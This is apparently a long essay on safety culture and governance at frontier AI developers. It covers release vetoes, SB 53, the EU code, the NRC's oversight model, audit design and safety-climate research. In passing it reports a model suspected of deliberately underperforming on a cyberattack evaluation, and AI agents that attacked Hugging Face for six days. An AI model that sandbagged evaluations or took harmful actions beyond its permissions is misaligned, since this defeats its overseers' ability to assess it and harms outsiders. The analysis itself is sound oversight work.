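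In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure their risk against one another's could lower their standards together.

Both companies would find it easier to stop if their rivals had to stop too. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman used a staff meeting in September to discuss a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers, although agreement looked difficult. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were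 adequate before passing each of a series of capability limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or how a company would pass the first check. Until developers settle those details, they can agree to the idea without knowing whether they would ever have to stop.

### What a veto costs

Dangerous models are presumably a minority, so even a good reviewer will stop many safe ones. A company might propose 40 releases a year, of which 2 are dangerous. If its reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous releases and wrongly stop 10% of the safe ones, they will on average make 1.8 correct stops and 3.8 mistaken ones. About two-thirds of their stops will be mistaken, and product teams will remember those.

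If each mistaken stop costs $20 million, the total is $76 million a year. The veto is still worth having if each dangerous release it stops would have done more than about $42 million of harm. But much of that harm would fall on outsiders, so managers may still see the veto as a loss to the business.

Delay can also harm users. A new model may fix security flaws in the old one, or make fewer mistakes when a doctor consults it, and people keep using the worse version while reviewers deliberate. Reviewers should compare a release with what customers are using now as well as with an ideal standard. People will stop a launch more readily if doing so delays it by a day instead of a month. Companies can make stops less disruptive, for example by holding back one risky feature or releasing to a small group of customers first.

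Requiring safety staff to sign off on a launch can have side effects that are hard to manage. Colleagues may start asking them when they will sign instead of what is wrong with the model. Staff who refuse too often may lose their influence or their jobs, so they learn to save their objections for the worst cases. Product engineers may also check their own work less carefully because they expect the safety team to catch mistakes. Airline dispatchers face commercial pressure too, but they have a federal licence to lose and a legal duty to refuse unsafe flights, while AI safety reviewers usually have no such licence or duty.

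NASA paid its technical authorities separately and let them escalate objections to its top leadership. An AI company could do the same, and could separate the people who look for problems from those who approve releases, so that testers have no stake in reaching a compromise. It could let executives overrule a refusal only in writing, with a copy to the board. It could also publish how many releases its reviewers delayed each year, for how long, and how often executives overruled them.

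## Turning government guidance into daily practice

Governments and standards bodies already ask AI companies for some of these arrangements. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, the executive who monitors a developer's most serious risks should stay out of research and product development. Such guidance has an effect only if someone in the company is responsible for carrying it out and colleagues can check whether it was done.

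### What the main texts ask for

Of the five texts that matter most to frontier developers, only California's SB 53 is itself a law. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets and tests its risk thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures this happens. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

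SB 53 lets companies decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks. This follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written after Governor Newsom asked for policy principles. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state relies on the industry's expertise but has independent ways to check its safety claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore makes companies produce evidence that can inform later rules. The paper also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, and it treats how detailed frameworks must be as an open question. That question matters a lot because a company can very easily follow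 a vague framework.

The EU code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of meeting the binding duties in the AI Act. Developers that don't sign it have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

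The code goes further on culture than the other four texts. It divides responsibility for severe risks between a board committee that oversees them, executives who own them, a separate executive who monitors them, and internal or external auditors. All these people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A further measure asks developers to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists possible signs of one:

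- leaders explain the safety framework to staff
- staff can challenge decisions about risk
- incentives discourage excessive risk-taking
- anonymous surveys show that staff know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so
- people use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports
- the company reminds staff every year of its whistleblower policy, and does not retaliate against those who go to the authorities

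These are only examples, so a company could point to the first and last and say little about incentives.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It requires top management to set an AI policy and assign roles. The organisation must also make sure staff are competent, audit itself, correct the problems it finds and provide a way to report concerns. The standard is voluntary, but customers can require it in a contract, and outside certifiers can check whether an organisation meets it. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. A certificate means that the organisation has a working management system, but not that any particular model is safe.

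The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is also voluntary. Govern, one of the four functions in the 2023 text, deals with culture. It calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and for organisations to train staff, manage the risks of other companies' software and foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset". In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. One of Govern's six categories concerns workforce diversity, so organisations that based their policies on the 2023 text should check them against the current version.

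The newest text is the White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

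The signatories disagree with some of the president's advisers about how much the accord settles. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord's four layers closely resemble the EU code's division of responsibility, so a developer that has signed both could use one structure for them. But none of the layers covers pay, dissent or protection for staff who raise concerns, so a company could comply with the whole accord while its employees are afraid to speak up.

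### From a requirement to a routine

To turn a requirement into practice, an organisation has to decide who is responsible for it, what that person does and when, what record this leaves, and what would show that the process had stopped working. Organisations are most likely to skip the last step, because people dislike describing in advance how their own process will deteriorate. The table shows one way a frontier developer could make these decisions.

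| Requirement | Owner | Routine | Record | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster a safety-first mindset (NIST) | Head of evaluations | Someone outside the launch team writes the case against each release | The case, and the approvers' replies | The cases get shorter and never change anything |
| Give risk staff enough resources (EU code) | The executive who monitors risk | Compare the time and chips requested with those granted, every quarter | Refused requests, with reasons | Tests end early before launches |
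| Let staff challenge decisions (EU code) | Chair of the release meeting | Ask for objections before anyone approves | Objections and answers | Months with no objections |
| Follow the published framework (SB 53) | Framework compliance lead | Match every promise to evidence before release | A list of promises, each linked to its evidence | The company rewrites a promise soon after missing it |
| Audit and correct (ISO/IEC 42001) | Head of internal audit | Trace ten recent model changes through the process, every quarter | Findings with deadlines | The same finding comes back |
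| Have outsiders test the controls (White House accord) | Board committee | The auditor chooses which controls to test, without notice | The full report, sent straight to the committee | Directors see only a summary written by managers |

The owner should be a person rather than a department, since a department can't be asked on a Tuesday morning why nothing happened.

The first row has the vaguest requirement, so it needs the most work. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on the last Thursday of the month. Three weeks earlier, the head of evaluations picks an engineer who has no part in the launch and gives that engineer four working days, access to all the transcripts and permission to talk to anyone. The engineer must write the strongest honest case against releasing the model in no more than three pages. The colleague who suspected that a model was holding back in a cyberattack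 test could pass the finding to the engineer, including the figure of one transcript in five. It would then reach the approvers as part of assigned work, without anyone having to file a complaint.

The approvers get the case ten days before the launch and answer each point in writing. They can accept the point and run another test, or explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. The case and the answers go into the release file. Twice a year, the head of evaluations rereads the cases and counts how many led to a change. If none of 15 did, it is more likely that the engineers have learned what the approvers want to read than that the models were excellent. The routine takes four days of one engineer's time per release, plus a few hours for each approver.

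A hospital needs a different version, because it can't change the model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a tool, made by the health software company Epic, that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. About 7% of patients had sepsis, so among 1,000 such patients the tool would catch about 23 of 70 cases and raise about 157 false alarms. Epic later revised the tool, but a hospital that had trusted Epic's own figures would have expected much better results.

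In the hospital, the owner could be a senior emergency doctor with the authority to switch the tool off. Before it goes live, the doctor has it run silently for three months so that staff can compare its warnings with what happened to the patients. After that, the doctor and a ward nurse spend an hour each month reviewing ten cases the tool missed and ten false alarms, and decide whether to keep the tool, change its alert threshold or stop using it. They record the counts, the decision and the date. Possible signs of failure include nurses dismissing alerts within seconds, the monthly meeting being cancelled repeatedly, or the developer updating the model without anyone repeating the silent test.

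The hospital's routine overlaps with voluntary guidance published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. They recommended that hospitals monitor the quality of AI tools after buying them, report safety events confidentially and train staff. A small hospital may not have a doctor to spare for this. It could share the work with other hospitals that use the same tool, though their patients may differ.

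### Keeping up with changes

Government guidance changes often, and the changes do not always appear where a compliance department would look. The president published the accord on his social media site, Truth Social. Its first deadlines appeared in a news report on 3 December 2026 and that evening in a White House post on X (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, four weeks later, the six companies are to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

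An organisation can handle such changes in four steps, illustrated here with the deadline for hiring an auditor:

1. **A named reader.** One person, with a deputy, checks a fixed list of official sources every week and logs whatever has changed. The reader logs the White House post on 4 December.
2. **A gap review.** The reader and the owner of the affected routine compare the new text with what the company does now. A company that already has outside researchers testing its models may find that nobody is checking whether its alarms reach the right people, which the accord also covers.
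3. **A dated decision.** An executive decides by 11 December to extend an existing contract, hire someone new or do nothing, and signs the reasons. "Do nothing" can be the right answer, but it needs a date and a name as well.
4. **Retraining.** Staff who will deal with the auditor learn what they may share and whom to ask if they are unsure.

Companies are most tempted to skip the fourth step. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after its president signed the accord, in a dispute that involved contact with outside evaluators. Whoever was right, the dispute shows why staff need clear rules before an auditor arrives.

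Some changes reduce or delay the work required. In 2026 the EU weakened its AI literacy duty and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and a company that had prepared for the old dates had to decide whether to continue as planned. Other guidance is hard to interpret. In June 2026 an executive order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. In August, De Mooy (2026) was still asking basic questions about the framework in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*. When guidance is this unclear, a reader can only record what is unknown and set a date to check again.

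SB 53 requires companies to publish their reasons when they materially change a framework. This will also gradually give outsiders the record they need to check, as Barkett and colleagues proposed, whether revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves. Companies will write those reasons with their lawyers, so readers should compare them with the dates of rivals' releases.

### How the US nuclear regulator oversees culture

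A regulator can't inspect a state of mind, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has found an indirect way to oversee culture. In its 2011 policy statement it defined nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals commit themselves to "emphasize safety over competing goals". The statement lists nine traits:

- leaders who show by their decisions that safety comes first
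- finding and fixing problems promptly
- personal accountability
- careful work processes
- continuous learning
- an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns
- effective communication about safety
- a respectful workplace
- a questioning attitude

The NRC and the industry later added a tenth trait, on decision-making. The statement is not a regulation, so the NRC can't fine a plant for lacking a questioning attitude. Since 2006, after the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse, its inspections have considered culture as a possible cause of things that have gone wrong. When inspectors find a fault, such as a valve that a crew reassembled wrongly, they also look for the main reason it happened. The crew may have skipped a step in the procedure because a supervisor was in a hurry. If several faults have the same main reason, the NRC raises it with the plant's managers.

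The NRC has five levels of oversight for reactors, with more scrutiny as performance gets worse. At the third level, it can ask for an independent assessment of a plant's safety culture if the plant missed a cultural cause in its own analysis. At the fourth, it expects the owner to bring in assessors from outside the company, and it also sends its own team to examine the culture.

Pilgrim, a nuclear plant in Massachusetts, reached the fourth level in September 2015 after repeated equipment problems and unplanned shutdowns. Its owner drew up a recovery plan. Late in 2016, the leader of an NRC inspection team described the team's early findings in an internal email, which the agency accidentally sent to an anti-nuclear campaigner. The email described staff as overwhelmed and some of the plan's corrections as hasty, and it mentioned a safety culture problem that "a bunch of talking probably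 won't fix". The inspectors had spent little more than a week comparing the plan with the work. The plant stayed open but did not return to normal oversight until March 2019, less than three months before it closed permanently.

In May 2025 an executive order told the NRC to overhaul its regulations and license reactors faster, so parts of this system may change.

### What an AI regulator could copy

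The most useful part for an AI regulator to copy is the order of the steps. It could first publish what it expects of a company's culture, without penalising anyone's attitudes, and then look for cultural causes whenever it investigates a real failure. After the Hugging Face attack, such a regulator would have asked why the observation in late May never reached the people who made decisions in July, and why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. If the company's own review missed the cultural causes, the regulator could require an outside assessment. Companies with clean records would have little extra work to do.

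The NRC also keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. They attend meetings, walk around and notice things that nobody has written down. OpenAI's plan to have four outside organisations assess its models from inside the company is similar, but OpenAI invited these organisations and can presumably ask them to leave.

An AI regulator would lack several things that make the NRC's approach work. The NRC licenses every reactor and can shut one down, whereas American AI developers need no licence. Its engineers also know what a correctly assembled valve looks like, while even the developers of an AI model may disagree about whether its behaviour is a fault. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Those on domestic safety regulation often recommend a single outside body with a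 clear mandate and deep technical expertise. They also note that AI systems are opaque and controlled by private companies, safety goals can be ambiguous, and much of the information is sensitive. Some therefore suggest that private auditors check governance and security under public supervision, while public staff evaluate the models whose failure would be most dangerous.

The EU's AI Office is the closest AI equivalent to a nuclear regulator. It can demand documents and test models, and the Commission can impose fines and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. In the United States, oversight has gone to a White House task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with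 a 120-day clock*). It may also let the industry create its own standards body (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The nuclear industry has such a body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but utilities that ignored its advice always faced a regulator that could close them. A US standards body for AI would have no comparable regulator behind it.

### Does compliance become a ritual?

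Each item in the table above produces a document, but a company can produce documents without becoming safer. An AI company might, for example, keep thorough minutes of release meetings where nobody disagrees. The accountancy scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, so organisations learn to build systems that are easy to audit.

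Research on other kinds of regulation supports this worry. Lauren Edelman and colleagues (2011) analysed 1,024 US court decisions on discrimination at work. They found that judges increasingly treated the existence of an anti-discrimination policy or grievance procedure as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly, often without asking whether it worked. If courts treated safety frameworks the same way, a well-written framework could protect a company from liability even if the company was careless about safety.

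Voluntary promises have a poor record when nobody enforces them. American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance, but faced no real penalty if they didn't. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. The White House accord also lacks any real penalty for companies that break their promises.

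Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Outsiders can't tell whether the other 373 complied, because the law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, and many may not have used any.

The most useful evidence concerns who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% actually did. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors in that group were 80% less likely to falsely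 report that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

Under the accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, and the auditor has no deadline. The Gujarat result suggests a cheap improvement. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and the task force could assign the auditors and have a second team repeat a sample of their checks. Paying auditors from the fund would be practical, but assigning them at random may not be yet, because few organisations can audit a frontier developer.

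Leaders can also make bad decisions despite written rules. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had sent emails calling for faster testing months before the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball, the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. OpenAI had a safety framework, an advisory group and a reporting policy at the time.

Defenders of written duties can answer that an engineer who wants to object is much better off with a text to cite. Many employees believe that nobody should speak up without solid data. "We promised to run this test and we haven't" requires no data or theory about what the model might do, and it is harder to dismiss than a bad feeling. George Galatis could press his case at the Millstone nuclear plant for so long partly because the plant's own safety analysis did not support what it was doing with its fuel.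 SB 53 strengthens such objections, since breaking a promise in a framework can now be a breach of the law. Outsiders can use written duties too. Duball reports that a class action over the Hugging Face attack also cites SB 53.

Some formal arrangements appear to work better than others. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades to see which programmes increased the share of women and Black people in management. Training and performance reviews achieved little by themselves. Workplaces that made a person or committee responsible for results did better, and their training also worked better. Employers chose their own programmes, so the more committed ones may have been more likely to make someone responsible. Even so, the finding is a good reason to fill in the owner column first.

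An engineer can cite the company's framework to support a request only if the framework makes a specific promise. A commitment to "appropriate" testing is too vague, and companies that can be sued over their frameworks have a reason to write that way. Regulators can counter this by asking for detail, so California's decision on how detailed frameworks must be deserves more attention than the size of the fine.

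A company can test whether one of its routines has become a formality. For example, the head of internal audit could remove one required test result from a practice release file and see whether any approver notices before signing.

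## Measuring safety culture and whether it prevents accidents

An auditor can check whether one routine still works by removing a test result from a practice file. Judging a whole organisation's safety culture is harder, and establishing whether that culture prevents accidents is harder still. Serious accidents are too rare for one company's count to show whether its culture prevents them. For example, a company that averages four serious incidents a year, each independent of the others, has about a 24% chance of having two or fewer next year even if nothing changes. If its incidents fell by half after a culture programme, the drop might therefore be due to chance.

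Researchers therefore usually survey staff at many workplaces and check whether those with better answers have fewer accidents.

### How a safety-climate survey works

In a safety-climate survey, staff say how far they agree with statements about their workplace. The Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire, for example, has 50 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (4). Its seven topics include managers' commitment to safety, their fairness after an accident, and workers' trust in one another's competence. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* divides climate in the same way. Three statements about managers, adapted for an AI company, might read:

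- Managers want us to follow the testing procedure even when a launch is close.
- Managers look the other way when someone skips a safety check.
- Managers act on safety problems as soon as they hear about them.

Suppose an engineer agrees with the first two statements and disagrees with the third. Agreeing normally scores 3 and disagreeing scores 2, but the second statement describes something bad, so agreeing with it scores only 2. The engineer's average is (3 + 2 + 2) / 3, or about 2.3. The questionnaire's developers treat an average below 2.7 as low and one above 3.3 as good.

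Researchers then average the scores across a team, provided its members roughly agree. If half the team gives the best answers and half gives the worst, the average is 2.5, but the team has no shared climate. A manager should find out why the two halves see the workplace so differently.

Researchers often use factor analysis to decide which survey statements belong together. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, describe it as a way to find a small number of factors behind many answers. If people who agree with one statement nearly always agree with another, the two probably measure the same thing. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, found surveys with as few as one factor and as many as 12. They also object to counting a job's danger as part of the safety climate, since firefighting is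 dangerous however well a fire service is run. An AI company would make the same mistake if it gave a team a lower safety climate score for testing whether models can help make weapons.

Survey answers also depend on rank. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that managers almost always had a more positive view of safety culture than the people doing the work. A single average can hide this gap, so companies should publish the answers of managers, engineers and contractors separately.

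### The link with accidents

In 2009, Michael Christian and colleagues combined 90 studies of workplace safety. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other.

| Safety climate compared with | Correlation | Share of variation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
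| Individuals' safety behaviour | 0.49 | 24% | 15,327 people |
| Groups' safety behaviour | 0.51 | 26% | 598 groups |
| Individuals' accidents and injuries | −0.14 | 2% | 27,639 people |
| Groups' accidents and injuries | −0.39 | 15% | 421 groups |

A correlation of 0.3 between safety climate and accidents accounts for 9% of the variation in accidents (0.3² = 0.09). The other 91% reflects other factors, such as the type of work, the equipment, measurement error and luck. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60% of workplaces with a below-average climate will have more accidents than average, compared with about 40% of those with an above-average climate. This difference can help a regulator choose which sites to inspect first, but it is a poor basis for declaring any one site safe.

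Christian and colleagues had adjusted these figures upwards to allow for unreliable surveys. Before the adjustment, the correlations with accidents were −0.11 for individuals and −0.34 for groups. The link is probably stronger for groups because averaging removes some of the differences in how individuals see the same workplace, and because a group has more accidents to count than one person.

*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) combined 203 samples with 186,440 people. It compared the demands of a job, such as hazards and complexity, with the resources it offers, such as knowledge, autonomy and support. The most important demand differed between industries, but in every industry a supportive environment explained more of the variation than any other resource. This suggests that the finding does not depend on one kind of machinery or danger, which is encouraging for AI,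 although none of the data came from AI companies.

Nuclear power is closer to AI in that its worst accidents are extremely rare. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a survey of 2,876 people at 63 US nuclear plants and found that plants with better survey results tended to do better on some measures of safety performance. With only 63 plants, however, a correlation weaker than about 0.25 is hard to distinguish from chance. The plants' records also consisted of minor faults and unplanned shutdowns rather than meltdowns, so the study can't show whether a good culture prevents the worst accidents.

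### How accidents can cause bad survey results

A poor safety climate may be a result of accidents as well as a cause. Suppose five of ten equally careful teams have an accident in 2025 through bad luck, and a researcher surveys all ten in January 2026. People in the unlucky teams have just seen a colleague hurt, so they rate their managers lower. The scores then correlate clearly with the 2025 accidents, although climate caused none of them.

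Beus and colleagues separated studies that counted injuries before the safety climate survey from those that counted them afterwards. For groups, past injuries predicted safety climate better than safety climate predicted future injuries. An earlier analysis by Sharon Clarke had found a stronger correlation with later injuries (−0.33) than with earlier ones (−0.22), but Beus and colleagues point out that Clarke had mixed studies of individuals with studies of groups. Safety climate still predicted later injuries in both analyses, so the link is not just a reaction to past accidents. However, only 12 of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues combined followed workplaces over time.

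Self-reported outcomes can also create a link. Gloomier employees may rate the company's managers worse and remember more near misses, so the two measures would correlate because both reflect mood. This is a bigger concern for safety behaviour, which researchers usually measured by asking the workers themselves.

For injuries, the bias may instead make the correlation look weaker than it is. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. If frightened staff hide injuries, the worst workplaces look safer than they are. Christian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between group climate and injuries in medical or official records, compared with −0.21 for injuries that workers reported to researchers. The second figure comes from only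 two samples, so the difference may be due to chance.

An AI company that counts incidents will face two problems. Most of its incident reports depend on someone choosing to file them, and a team that has just had a public failure will probably give less favourable answers in safety culture surveys for months.

### Programmes to change culture

The best way to find out whether culture prevents accidents is to change it in some places and not in others. In 2002 Dov Zohar published an experiment of this kind with supervisors at an equipment-maintenance centre. Researchers repeatedly asked workers about recent conversations with their supervisor and calculated how often safety came up. Each week, one group of supervisors received their own results, which their managers also saw. Those supervisors began to talk about safety more often, while those in the comparison groups did not. Minor injuries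 fell, climate scores rose and more workers wore earplugs.

The earplugs are persuasive evidence because an observer can count them. The experiment also had comparison groups, which most studies in this field lack, but it took place at one site and the injuries were minor. An AI company could easily copy the method by asking engineers each week whether their last conversation with their team lead was about safety, the deadline or both.

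Hospitals have tried many culture programmes, including team training and ward visits by senior executives. Sallie Weaver and colleagues (2013) reviewed 33 studies of these programmes, 29 of which reported some improvement in safety culture or patients' outcomes. They rated the evidence as weak because most studies compared the same hospital before and after the programme. Genesis Health System, which runs hospitals in Iowa, reported that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years, which is longer than some AI companies have existed. That result depends on how staff defined a serious safety event, and the report had no comparison group.

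A comparison group can change an evaluation's conclusion. In 2011 Amirta Benning and colleagues published an evaluation of a programme meant to improve leadership, culture and clinical routines in English hospitals, comparing nine hospitals in the programme with nine others. Many aspects of care improved, but generally by about the same amount in both groups. Without the comparison, the researchers could easily have credited the programme with the whole improvement. The programme may still have helped in ways that took longer to appear, or the other hospitals may have adopted similar ideas on their own.

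Johnny Dyreborg and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies of efforts to prevent accidents in workplaces generally. Programmes aimed at safety climate had modest effects over short periods. Engineering controls worked better, especially those that protect people whatever they decide to do, such as a saw guard that nobody can remove. The AI equivalent is a test environment with no connection to the internet. It protects outsiders even if the on-call engineer misjudges an alert, though someone still has to build it correctly.

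Surveys may also fail to show whether a programme is working. Cooper and Phillips surveyed a packaging company's staff before and after a campaign to change their behaviour, and found that changes in climate scores did not necessarily match changes in what people did. In a review for the US nuclear regulator, the government research laboratory PNNL called for more attention to how organisations create and maintain a safety culture. Without knowing this, a company that copies a successful programme can't tell which parts made it work.

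### Can good organisations prevent every accident?

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations think that culture can make even very hazardous work safe for long periods. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have two properties:

- **Complex interactions:** parts affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand.
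- **Tight coupling:** one failure leads to the next so fast that nobody has time to improvise.

A nuclear reactor has both complex interactions and tight coupling. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so one lecturer's illness does not cause a wider failure. Perrow added that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. People on the spot need freedom to deal with surprises, but a fast-moving failure requires central control and drilled responses. He doubted that one organisation could provide both.

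Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues believed they had seen organisations let people act alone and still keep their decisions consistent, on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear plant. In 1987 the psychologist Karl Weick explained how culture could make this possible. If training and shared stories give everyone the same assumptions, managers can expect people to make consistent decisions without supervision. In an AI company with such a culture, an engineer on call at night would stop a run for the same reasons as the head of safety.

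The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, some of which came from the safety measures themselves, in a record that had seemed to favour the optimists because no weapon had ever exploded by accident with a nuclear yield. In January 1968, for example, a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear bombs crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. It had been watching the base's early-warning radar so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. If a bomb had gone off, they might have lost both the radar and the aircraft at once and concluded that an attack had begun. Sagan also found that secrecy and the wish to avoid blame kept the military from learning from such events.

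La Porte and his colleague Gene Rochlin replied that they had never claimed accidents were impossible, and had asked how some organisations have so few. The dispute is hard to settle because either side can explain almost any record. High-reliability researchers can say that an organisation that has an accident was not reliable enough, while Perrow's supporters can say that a decade without one only means it has not happened yet.

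Both sides offer AI companies useful lessons. The agents that attacked Hugging Face interacted in ways nobody at OpenAI had foreseen, which fits Perrow's account. But the attack lasted six days, so people had time to stop it if they had understood it. Carrier crews launch and land aircraft thousands of times, so they get far more practice than AI researchers do with a model nobody has run before. Where practice is impossible, Perrow's advice to change the system looks safer than relying on skilled people. A company could loosen the coupling by running fewer agents at once and keeping their environments separate.

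Kroll and colleagues draw on Perrow to criticise AI companies for trying to make systems safe one component at a time. They argue that safety depends on how people, software, incentives and organisations interact, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. Their example is a model that American health services used to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted medical costs, which its developers treated as a measure of illness. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the model underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though the developers had been concerned about bias.

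By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't expect to fix safety by changing its culture alone. Kroll and colleagues want cultural changes, including senior safety roles and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. They say these measures can reduce risk but never "solve" it. A curmudgeon who can't see the test results, or has no influence over the launch date, will prevent very little. Kroll and colleagues' approach also makes it hard to tell which change helped or what to fix first, because it treats everything as interacting with everything else. Experiments like Zohar's are useful here, as long as nobody expects one successful change to make the whole organisation safe.

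### Rating AI companies from outside

Outsiders can rarely survey an AI company's staff or count its accidents, so they mostly rate its documents. For example, the Future of Life Institute's score for Meta's whistleblowing policy more than doubled in eight months, although Meta was still writing its procedure for reporting AI risks. A better score doesn't show that anyone at the company finds it easier to speak up.

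The ratings of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues have the same weakness. Their governance criteria cover risk culture, including whether staff can speak up, but they caution that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A company could earn a high score for its speak-up culture with a paragraph that its engineers have never read. Across all 65 criteria, total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

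An outsider with access to a company can compare its statements with the evidence. In November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In a separate assessment that month, based partly on internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers could not have worked out that rate from the company's public documents.

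This is only weak evidence about Anthropic's culture. The company may have misjudged a fast-changing trend in August rather than played it down, and it gave METR the access it needed to disagree. But Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

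Other people want such checks to become routine. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. The lowest is a short audit with limited access to private information. The highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Most companies could manage the lowest level fairly soon, but the highest needs methods that don't yet exist.

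An audit of safety culture would have to include private conversations with staff. The Baker panel ran its own survey and interviewed workers at BP's refineries, which is how it learned that some incidents went unreported.

### Surveys of AI workers

In an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity. Nearly a quarter thought their company overstated what its AI could do.

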